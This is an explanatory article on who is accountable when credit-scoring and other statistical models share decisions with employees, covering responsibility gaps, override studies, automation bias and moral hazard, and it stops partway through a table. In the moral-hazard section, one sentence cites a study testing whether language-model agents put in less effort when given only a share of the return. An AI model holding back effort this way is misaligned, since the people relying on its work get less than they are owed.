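# Accountability when learning algorithms and employees share decisions inside an organisation

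## How an algorithm and an employee come to share a decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies make many routine decisions in two steps. A statistical model fitted to records of past cases produces a recommendation, and an employee then accepts, changes or rejects it. An override is the employee's choice to depart from the recommendation, and deference is the choice to follow it, with or without checking. The organisation later retrains the model, which means updating it on newer data that the model's own recommendations often helped to produce.

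When a decision turns out badly, it is hard to say who is accountable. The employee made the decision, but on the model's advice. The model team, which builds, retrains and releases the model, supplied that advice but never looked at the case. The manager who arranged the work may not know the case exists. Each of them can blame someone else with some justification, and the organisation still has to work out whether to train its staff, fix its model or change how the work is arranged.

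### One loan, once round the loop

An imaginary lender to small businesses uses a model that estimates the chance that each applicant will default and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation and can override it. The lender retrains the model every month, and defaults appear about a year after a loan is issued.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. According to the study's slides, staff decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and the model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back and showed them the model's output.

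Suppose a bakery applies to the imaginary lender in March. The model estimates a 6% chance that the bakery will default, which is below the 8% cut-off, so it recommends approval. Several people have acted before any officer opens the file. The model team chose which past loans the model learned from and which outcome it predicts, and released that month's version. A manager chose the cut-off and decided which applications need human review. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes the same split in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). It explains that a scoring company or the bank's own staff may build the model, while each bank decides how much weight the scores get and where they enter the process.

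Besides supplying a score, a vendor can shape how frontline staff, the employees who receive the recommendations, are able to disagree with them. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with lenders that relied on an outside company's machine-generated credit scores. They worked with the company to add a slider to its platform that let lenders incorporate their own judgement into the score, and gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of the lenders.

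The officer then decides. She might refuse the loan because she knows that the bakery's landlord is about to redevelop the building, which the application form has no field for. She might approve it after checking the accounts and agreeing with the model, or because forty more files are waiting. The two approvals look identical in the lender's records, but her manager can still learn something from how often officers override the model. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, frequent overrides would suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies or objectives, which makes them a matter for whoever set the policy or chose the model as much as for the officers.

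The officer approves the loan, and over the next year repayment depends mostly on the borrower, the landlord and the economy. If the bakery defaults the following March, the default alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because about six in every hundred such loans fail even when a 6% estimate is exactly right. The lender's staff record the default beside the score and the officer's action. Had she refused the loan, there would be no repayment to record, a problem known as selective labels. The model team includes the record in the next monthly retraining. By then they have already retrained the model twelve times since the application, and the version that scored the bakery survives only if somebody archived it.

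The officer also learns, if someone tells her about the default and she remembers the file. What she learns depends on what the model recommended, and the model's next version depends on what she approved. This mutual dependence is called coupled learning.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who call somebody "responsible" for the bakery loan may mean different things. The weakest is that the person caused the loss. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) applies the standard test of causation to organisations, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The officer's approval, the manager's choice of 8% over 5%, and a retraining that moved the bakery's score from 9% to 6% all meet this test. Thompson therefore distinguishes being one cause among many from being singled out as *the* cause, which requires a further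 judgement about what one could expect of a person in that position. He also rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". "The model would have approved it anyway" is a version of this excuse, and if it clears one person, it clears each of the others too, leaving no one responsible.

Blame requires fault as well as causation. For Thompson, people are at fault only if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and he interprets both excuses narrowly. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, so an executive can be at fault for a mistake she did not specifically foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. Compulsion in an office is usually just a poor set of options. An officer who is given four minutes per file did not choose that limit, and a fair judgement of her has to start from what she could have done in that time.

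Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or a penalty, and a court can sometimes make the lender pay without finding any employee blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must compensate leaves out much that is useful in the wider idea of responsibility.

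Accountability, by contrast, is a relation between parties. Many writers on algorithms borrow their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) with European public bodies in mind. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

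For the loan officer, the forum might be the head of credit. The officer is accountable if her job obliges her to explain why she approved the bakery's loan, if the head of credit can question her and judge her answer, and if consequences may follow, such as a lost bonus or a lower lending limit. A log of overrides that nobody reviews provides only transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability. A rule that caps overrides at 10% of files is control rather than accountability, because it directs conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify a decision.

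The definition still fits her a little awkwardly, because she accepted a score and can explain why she accepted it but not the score itself. The model team could perhaps explain the score, but it may have to account to its own manager only for average accuracy, not for how the model scores bakeries. The model cannot be the actor. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) repeat a comparison by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since it plays a causal part but intends nothing. They also write that a person at fault for a harm is almost always an appropriate person to hold accountable, but that people who did nothing wrong may have to answer too, because of their rank, their ability to explain or their ability to pay.

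### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) described the problem of many hands long before workplaces used machine learning: when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. If the lender punishes individuals for a loss, it will punish some who could not have prevented it, but if only the lender as a whole is held responsible, careless employees are treated the same as careful ones.

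Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign accountability. It can hold the organisation to account as a unit, without searching for individuals. It can start with the highest official and let superiors question their subordinates down the chain of command. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which he considers far more adequate morally. An outside regulator can often hold only the organisation to account, but the head of credit needs to know what each person contributed in order to decide whom to retrain and what to change, and the loop obscures this.

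Responsibility is harder to assign when the results of a decision take time to appear. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because committee members often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. The same happens at a lender that retrains its model every month but waits a year to see defaults. An engineer can release twelve versions and change jobs before the first default appears.

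In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and added three more barriers to accountability: developers who dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, people who blame the computer, and firms that own software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list for machine learning. One group may frame the problem and pick the data, others may choose the type of model and train it, and others may monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow at every later stage. If the team builds on an outside model, the many people who made that model are involved too. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet.

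Statistical models also make it easier to blame a bug, because they are expected to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it meets that standard, its developers can call any wrong diagnosis expected. If its accuracy is markedly lower, they may still blame a "bug" when the real cause was negligence. Someone defending a credit model with the same accuracy could likewise say that the bakery was one of the six expected errors in every hundred cases.

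Thompson concedes that even when a thorough search finds individual faults, their sum often seems small compared with the harm. He therefore asks who had the knowledge and authority to change a flawed process and failed to do so. By that test, responsibility at the lender lies less with the officer than with whoever decided to allow four minutes per file.

### Matthias and the learning machine

A case of many hands has too many contributors. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a different problem, in which no contributor has enough control to be responsible.

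He starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Learning disrupts this division because the machine's behaviour no longer follows from anything the manufacturer fixed in advance.

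Matthias describes an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own parameters after installation. Even with a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach their optimum, a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls these cases the responsibility gap.

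Matthias's argument applies less directly to the lender than to his hardest cases, which are machines that learn while they operate. The lender's model changes only when it is retrained each month. Someone on the model team releases each new version and can test it first, so every release involves a human choice that can be examined.

Matthias also sets aside cases in which a human checks the system's output. In a footnote to his discussion of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he mentions the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the system was meant for places without experts. At the lender, the loan officer fills the expert's role. She can solve the problem only if she is able to supervise the system, and Matthias argues near the end of the paper that a human cannot supervise a machine that has an informational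 advantage over her. An officer who cannot tell a bad score from a good one has little control over the decision she signs.

### The reply that somebody chose to deploy it

Critics of Matthias mostly accept that nobody could have predicted the particular error, but they deny that this settles who is responsible, because somebody chose to use the machine. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without having tried to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Königs argues that her inability to predict its behaviour does not excuse her and, if anything, gave her a reason to take more care. On this view, a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone took due care and the machine's autonomy still removes responsibility. Königs complains that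 those who believe in such gaps have never specified when that happens.

He does not rule such cases out. He also puts his engineer in sole charge of design, construction and operation, expressly to exclude the problem of many hands from the example, but that problem does arise inside a lender.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a case much closer to a shared decision. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his confidently diagnoses it as benign. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. One reply, which they attribute to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for it, so the radiologist is responsible for the error. But it is hard to say what he should have done differently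 given what he knew, since following the more accurate adviser looks like due care. Lang and colleagues conclude that the responsibility gap is real and propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers each voluntarily take on part of the responsibility for errors that are not, strictly speaking, their fault.

Hilbert (2026) gives the newest and most sweeping version of the reply in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, pointing out that every machine-learning system optimises an objective that a person specified. People also choose the training data, the setting and the safeguards, and decide afterwards whether to correct what goes wrong. Like the maker of a die, they don't choose each outcome, but they do set the range of possible outcomes. One of Hilbert's cases is a health-risk algorithm whose designers chose past healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, which skewed access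 to care against Black patients. Hilbert would have courts ask whether the conduct is attributable to each party, whether that party's choices caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility it should bear.

This is a good argument that someone is always responsible, but it is much weaker on who. Hilbert's unsolved problems include how to divide responsibility when many contributors build one system, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, and what to do about harms that surface only after deployment. The parties in the scheme are also mostly companies and users. "The lender" may be a sufficient answer in court and still leave the head of credit with no idea how to choose between the officer, the model team and the manager. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that liability belongs with the organisation, which decides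 whether to deploy a system and how much authority to grant it, but that the organisation has to build that accountability into the deployment before the system acts.

### Three separate failures

An accountability gap exists whenever nobody answers for an outcome, or the person who answers could not control it. This can happen even when people have some control over the machine. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the usual concept defective and would replace it with two others, difficulty in identifying who is to blame and misalignment of control. The lender can have either problem, as well as a failure of incentives.

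Sometimes nobody can find the cause of a bad outcome. For example, a bakery defaults on its loan, but the model version that scored it is no longer available and the records do not show whether the loan officer read the file. Somebody may well be at fault, and better records might have shown who.

No archive would help an officer who lacked authority. The head of credit questions her because her name is on the approval, though other people chose the model, the cut-off and the four minutes. She had the formal right to approve, but others held most of the decision authority, meaning the power to determine what is decided. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", and *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) lists lending among the settings where employees paired with AI may carry a disproportionate share of perceived accountability.

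Employees may also have no incentive to take care. The loan officer relies on the model to catch bad risks, the model team relies on the officer, and both have collected their bonuses by the time a borrower defaults. This can happen even when the lender keeps perfect records and gives everyone ample authority. In the bakery's case, the log shows that no one checked the lease, although anyone could have, and no one stood to lose by skipping the check.

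## When employees override the algorithm and when they follow it

A loan officer can follow a recommendation or override it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. A recommendation counts as wrong here if the other decision would have been better given everything the lender could have found out at the time, so a later default alone doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong.

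| | The officer follows the model | The officer overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | A good decision, whether or not she checked it | A new error: she refuses a sound bakery because the owner seemed nervous |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | The model's error stands: she approves the bakery without asking about the lease | A rescue: she refuses the bakery because its landlord is about to redevelop the building |

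Suppose reviewers recheck 100 files and conclude that the model was wrong on 12. One officer overrode 10 recommendations, 9 of which were wrong. She left 3 of the model's errors in place and added 1 of her own, so she finished with 4 errors. A colleague also overrode 10, but only 1 of those was wrong. He left 11 errors in place and added 9, so he finished with 20, which is worse than the 12 the lender would have had by following the model every time.

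Both officers have an override rate of 10%, so a manager cannot tell from the rate alone which of them to imitate. Counting errors is not enough either, because a loan that defaults usually costs the lender far more than rejecting a good one.

### Private information in hiring, retail and the courts

The main argument for letting staff override the model is that they have private information, meaning facts about a case that the model lacks, as when the officer knows the landlord's plans. The difficulty for an employer is that employees acting on a prejudice or a hunch also override the model, and may be just as confident.

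*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) models a hiring manager who sees each applicant's test score and also forms a private, partly informative impression. She may be biased by tastes or mistaken beliefs that do the firm no good. Better private information and greater bias both lead her to overrule the test more often, so the frequency of overruling cannot distinguish them, but the quality of her hires can. If managers overrule the test only when they know better, those who do it most should end up with the best workers.

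The economists checked this against records from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could overrule the ratings. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer in a job that the median worker left after 99 days. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that their applicant pools allowed. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

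The study was not an experiment, and its records do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, though the gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was small and uncertain. At the firms that measured output per hour, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. This is fairly strong evidence against those managers' judgement. But the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, which gave them little chance to discover their mistakes, and the work was simple. The same may not be true of a loan officer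 who visits an applicant's bakery.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised it on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool fitted to past sales has little data on a new part, whereas a merchant may have heard about it from suppliers. If so, banning all overrides would have lost the useful ones, and limiting them to newer products would have been better.

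Another response is to change what employees can override. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a plain-language account of that experiment, suggests letting buyers choose which products to stock while the algorithm divides the stock among the shops. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested a related arrangement at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. The data covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the study's web appendix. The merchants' changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

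These were separate experiments, so the change from a loss to a gain does not prove that adjusting inputs is better than overruling outputs. It does show that the 2020 result does not hold for merchants in general. The 2025 experiment also confirmed that better forecasts do not necessarily increase profit. A manager who grades merchants only on forecast accuracy could therefore reprimand someone for a profitable override.

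Other recent work is less favourable to employees. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. However, their downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved the forecast.

People in the same job can also differ a great deal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected further details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these to a machine-learning model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful judges. The successful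 judges had apparently been using these details, while their colleagues were reacting to something else. A court that withdrew discretion from all its judges, or sent them all on the same course, would ignore this difference.

### When the score itself is wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded to faulty recommendations at work, which researchers can seldom observe outside a laboratory. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, and they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call in the tool's top risk group. A software fault caused some of the inputs to be calculated wrongly, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers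 later worked out what the scores should have been.

The workers used the tool's scores but also relied on their own judgement. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring calls and fewer low-scoring ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool placed in the top risk group, but only 57% of those it had placed there by mistake. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and outside the top risk group they showed no clear pattern of spotting scores that were too high.

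The investigators' later findings mostly support the workers. In that same 11-to-15 band, the agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they did not visit, which is the selective-labels problem again.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still look up the underlying records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. It remains unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The study defines a "correct" score as the one the model would have produced from correct inputs, so it shows only that workers caught bad data they could see for themselves. They might not catch a mistake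 that the model makes when everything is working as designed. For accountability, this means it is reasonable to expect an employee to notice a false input if she can see the true one, but not if she sees only the score.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a newer trial, tested whether a similar risk score helps children. In a sample of 4,681, it randomly assigned which reported families' cases would have the score available. Teams of about five social workers decided whom to investigate and could consult the score if they wished. Children whose cases had the score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, while the overall share of cases investigated stayed the same.

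The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions, yet they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching for a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. A manager who judged the tool by how often staff followed it would have called it a failure. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because law and practice ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself for a group of families.

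### Why staff fail to use what they know

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook available information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the loan officer never asks about the lease because the bakery's score looks fine. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the loan officer refuses a loan to a sound business whose healthy accounts are on her desk. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make more themselves.

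Time pressure and complicated tasks can make overreliance worse, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Part of the reason may be that agreeing takes less effort. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her, and that experts spend significant time reconciling such contradictions. A loan officer with four minutes for each file saves that time by agreeing. By the fortieth file she may be too tired to connect the address on the form with what she has heard about the building, so the lender gets no benefit from what she knows.

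More checking does not always help. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read answers from a version of GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People tend to look for support for what they already believe, so a record of the officer opening the bakery's accounts would not show that she had tested the recommendation.

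Overconfidence is hard to train away. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people classify images and let them hand any image to an AI system. In another condition, the AI system handed images to people. The pair beat the AI system working alone only when the AI system delegated. People delegated poorly because they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, not because they were averse to the AI system. Teaching them to keep a task when certain and pass it on when unsure helped only slightly, because following that rule requires the same self-knowledge. A lender that tells its officers to override the algorithm "only when you're confident" may be disappointed for the same reason.

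An algorithm's advice can lead people to change a judgement that was already right. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reanalyses an experiment in which participants estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final answer worse in 32% of those cases, or roughly one in nine predictions overall. Most organisations would not notice this because they record only the final decision, not the employee's judgement before seeing the advice.

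### Are the two better together?

Complementarity means that a human and an AI system together do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The researchers drew 370 effect sizes from these experiments. They expressed them as Hedges' *g*, which puts accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

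People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On the measures these experiments used, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
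| Tasks of creating content | +0.19, not statistically different from zero |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 |

The last two rows matter most for an employer. One experiment used the same AI accuracy and set-up for several tasks. The AI system was right 73% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. The AI system was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Telling people how confident the AI system was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

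If a lender's model predicts default much better than its officers do, an officer who can override it will probably make the lender's decisions somewhat less accurate, however conscientious she is. The manager who gave her that power is the person to question about the drop in accuracy. The manager may have a good answer, because average accuracy ignores how much harm each error does, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very damaging mistakes.

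These results do not settle the matter for current models. The experiments predate years of rapid progress, and progress changes the factor that mattered most, how strong the AI system is relative to the person. Even within the period, the average was not stable, and Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. They also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that the participants' success probably came partly from knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows. Many participants in the studies were crowdworkers or students doing a researcher's task, without years of job experience or a borrower they could telephone.

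In an update published in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. They covered only generative AI, which produces text or images, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as something to investigate further rather than as proof.

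So the shortfall persists with newer systems, at least in published experiments. The newest models are probably underrepresented because peer review takes time. The update also excludes simple predictive models such as the lender's credit score, so the lender would have to measure its own officers against its own model.

### What a log of overrides leaves out

The lender's log records only whether the officer followed or overrode the algorithm on each file. To judge her fairly, a reviewer would need to find out what she knew, what she could have checked and what she did about it.

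An officer who refuses the bakery because of the lease is justified in overriding the algorithm, even if the landlord later drops the plan and the bakery thrives. Her colleague who refuses it because the owner seemed nervous is careless, whether or not the bakery later collapses. If the head of credit judges the two officers by results, she may praise the careless one.

Deference can also be justified or blind. An officer who reads the accounts, asks about the premises, finds nothing wrong and approves the loan has done her job, even if the borrower defaults. The same may be true of an officer who cannot check a model that has a better record than hers, like the radiologist in the case described by Lang and colleagues. An officer who approves without opening the file has deferred blindly, though the four-minute limit may partly excuse her.

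A log that shows employees agreeing with a model does not prove that the model influenced them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that placed over 70% of applicants in different score bands, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. On average, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. Many decisions must have agreed with the displayed score, but the officers would mostly have made the same decisions after seeing the other one, so they would have little basis for blaming the model. A lender cannot assume that its own officers are as independent, because the university's score was a rough signal within a much broader review and did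 not recommend a decision. The admissions officers' independence also does not prove that they chose well, which the experiment did not test.

Employees can become less willing to follow an algorithm when they know that someone will see how often they do so. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got further, better-paid work. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI system's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and was less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. It was no better at choosing when to switch. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to look for expected accuracy, but they worried that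 relying heavily on the AI system would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. A loan officer who thinks her manager sees a low override rate as laziness has a similar reason to reject a few recommendations that she believes are right.

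## How shared decisions weaken the incentive to take care

Checking a file properly takes the loan officer time, while most of the benefit goes to the lender. The same is true of an engineer who spends a week cleaning data before releasing the next model version. Economists call this moral hazard. People tend to put in too little effort when it is burdensome and others cannot easily observe it. This can happen without bias or bad faith, and it gets worse when two groups produce one result together.

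### Two groups, one result

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed groups whose members share what they jointly produce but cannot be paid for their individual effort, because nobody observes it. At the lender, the members are the model team and the loan officers. The credit model is not a member, because effort is no burden to it and it gains nothing from a good loan. The distinction may be less clear for newer systems. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models choose their effort as Holmström's theory predicts when they receive only a share of the return.

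Suppose careful work by the model team adds 10 to the lender's profit and takes time and trouble that the team values at 6. The same figures apply to careful work by the officers, and the two groups split the extra profit equally.

| | Officers take care | Officers do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model team takes care** | Each group gains 4 | Model team loses 1, officers gain 5 |
| **Model team does not** | Model team gains 5, officers lose 1 | Each group gains 0 |

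A group that takes care puts in effort worth 6 and gets back 5 from it, whatever the other group does. So neither takes care, and both end up with nothing, though each would have gained 4 if both had. As Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, someone who shirks keeps all the benefit of the saved effort, while everyone shares the loss.

No other way of dividing the profit makes care worthwhile for both groups. The model team will take care only if its pay falls by at least 6 when profit drops from 20 to 10. The two groups' pay falls by 10 in total, so the officers' pay can fall by at most 4, which is less than the 6 they save by slacking. Profit is 10 whichever group slacked, so no formula based on profit alone can punish only the group at fault.

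Holmström's remedy is to stop paying out everything the groups produce. The lender could pay each group 10 if the extra profit reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. A group that slacks then saves 6 but loses 10. Somebody outside both groups has to keep the money when they miss the target, and Holmström saw this as a new role for a firm's owner. This is one reason a firm with such an owner may do better than a partnership whose members divide everything among themselves.

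Rasmusen describes several weaknesses in this remedy. If the groups miss the target, they will want to cancel the agreement and share the 10 they earned. An owner entitled to that money will refuse, but then gains if they fail. Everyone might also slack under the scheme, because officers who expect the model team to slack would spend 6 on care and earn nothing. This version of the theory also assumes that effort alone determines the result. At the lender, some loans default however careful everyone is, so an all-or-nothing target would sometimes punish both groups even when they had been careful.

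Rasmusen also shows that the threat of random punishment can sometimes get people who dislike risk to work without an outside owner. In the "massacre" version, everyone except one randomly chosen member pays when the result is poor. This may restore effort, but it falls well short of accountability because the people who pay need not have done anything wrong.

Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that sharing a bonus weakens effort. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* analysed payroll records from a copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams. It attributed two-thirds of the scheme's inefficiency to incentives and free riding within teams, and the rest to the simple form of the bonus. These figures come from fitting an economic model to the records, not from an experiment. Miners can also probably see more of each other's work than loan officers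 and engineers can.

A lender can also look for better evidence of what each person did. Holmström (2016) restates the principle in his Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a further measure is worth using if and only if it carries extra information about the person's actions. A record that the officer telephoned the landlord meets this test. So do default rates at other lenders, which she does not control, because they help to separate the effect of her decisions from that of a bad year for bakeries. The same principle supports holding back part of a bonus until the loans have had time to fail.

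Although Holmström supports bonuses, he now thinks that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. He cites the US bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but badly aimed bonuses led some managers to sell fake accounts. Comparing colleagues can also damage cooperation, which matters if the lender wants its officers to tell the model team about errors.

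### The right to decide and the power to decide

Moral hazard also depends on who has the final say. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its theory, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority even though the boss keeps formal authority. Overload makes this more likely, because a boss with too many decisions cannot learn enough about each of them.

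The loan officer with four minutes per file is in the same position as the overloaded boss, even though she is near the bottom of the hierarchy. The people who built the model and set the cut-off have the real authority.

Giving the employee more control over the model would not fully solve the problem, because authority also affects effort. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss who investigates more can prevent more bad choices but also discourages the subordinate from investigating, because researching a proposal is less worthwhile if the boss is likely to overrule it.

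### How a better model can lower profit

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this trade-off to an employer who has an employee and an AI system. The employer and the employee each have a favourite option. The employer earns *B* from its own favourite and a smaller amount, *αB*, from the employee's, so *α* measures how closely their interests match. Some other options are so bad that both would rather do nothing than choose blindly.

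The manager first gives the final say to either the employee or the AI system. The employee then chooses how much effort to put into investigating the options. Her effort, *e*, is the probability that she learns what the options are worth. The AI system learns this with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and identifies the option the employer prefers. The side without the final say can report what it has found, and the other side then chooses.

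If the AI system has the final say, the employer's expected profit is *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*. The first term comes from cases that the AI system settles, and the second from cases where it finds nothing but the employee finds something. Her work affects the decision only in those cases, so a more reliable system gives her less reason to work. In Athey and colleagues' example, which uses a simple cost of effort, she chooses *e* = 1 − *E*.

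The table applies their formula to an employer that earns 100 from its own favourite and 80 from the employee's.

| Chance that the AI system finds the answer | Employee's effort | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI system) | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 |
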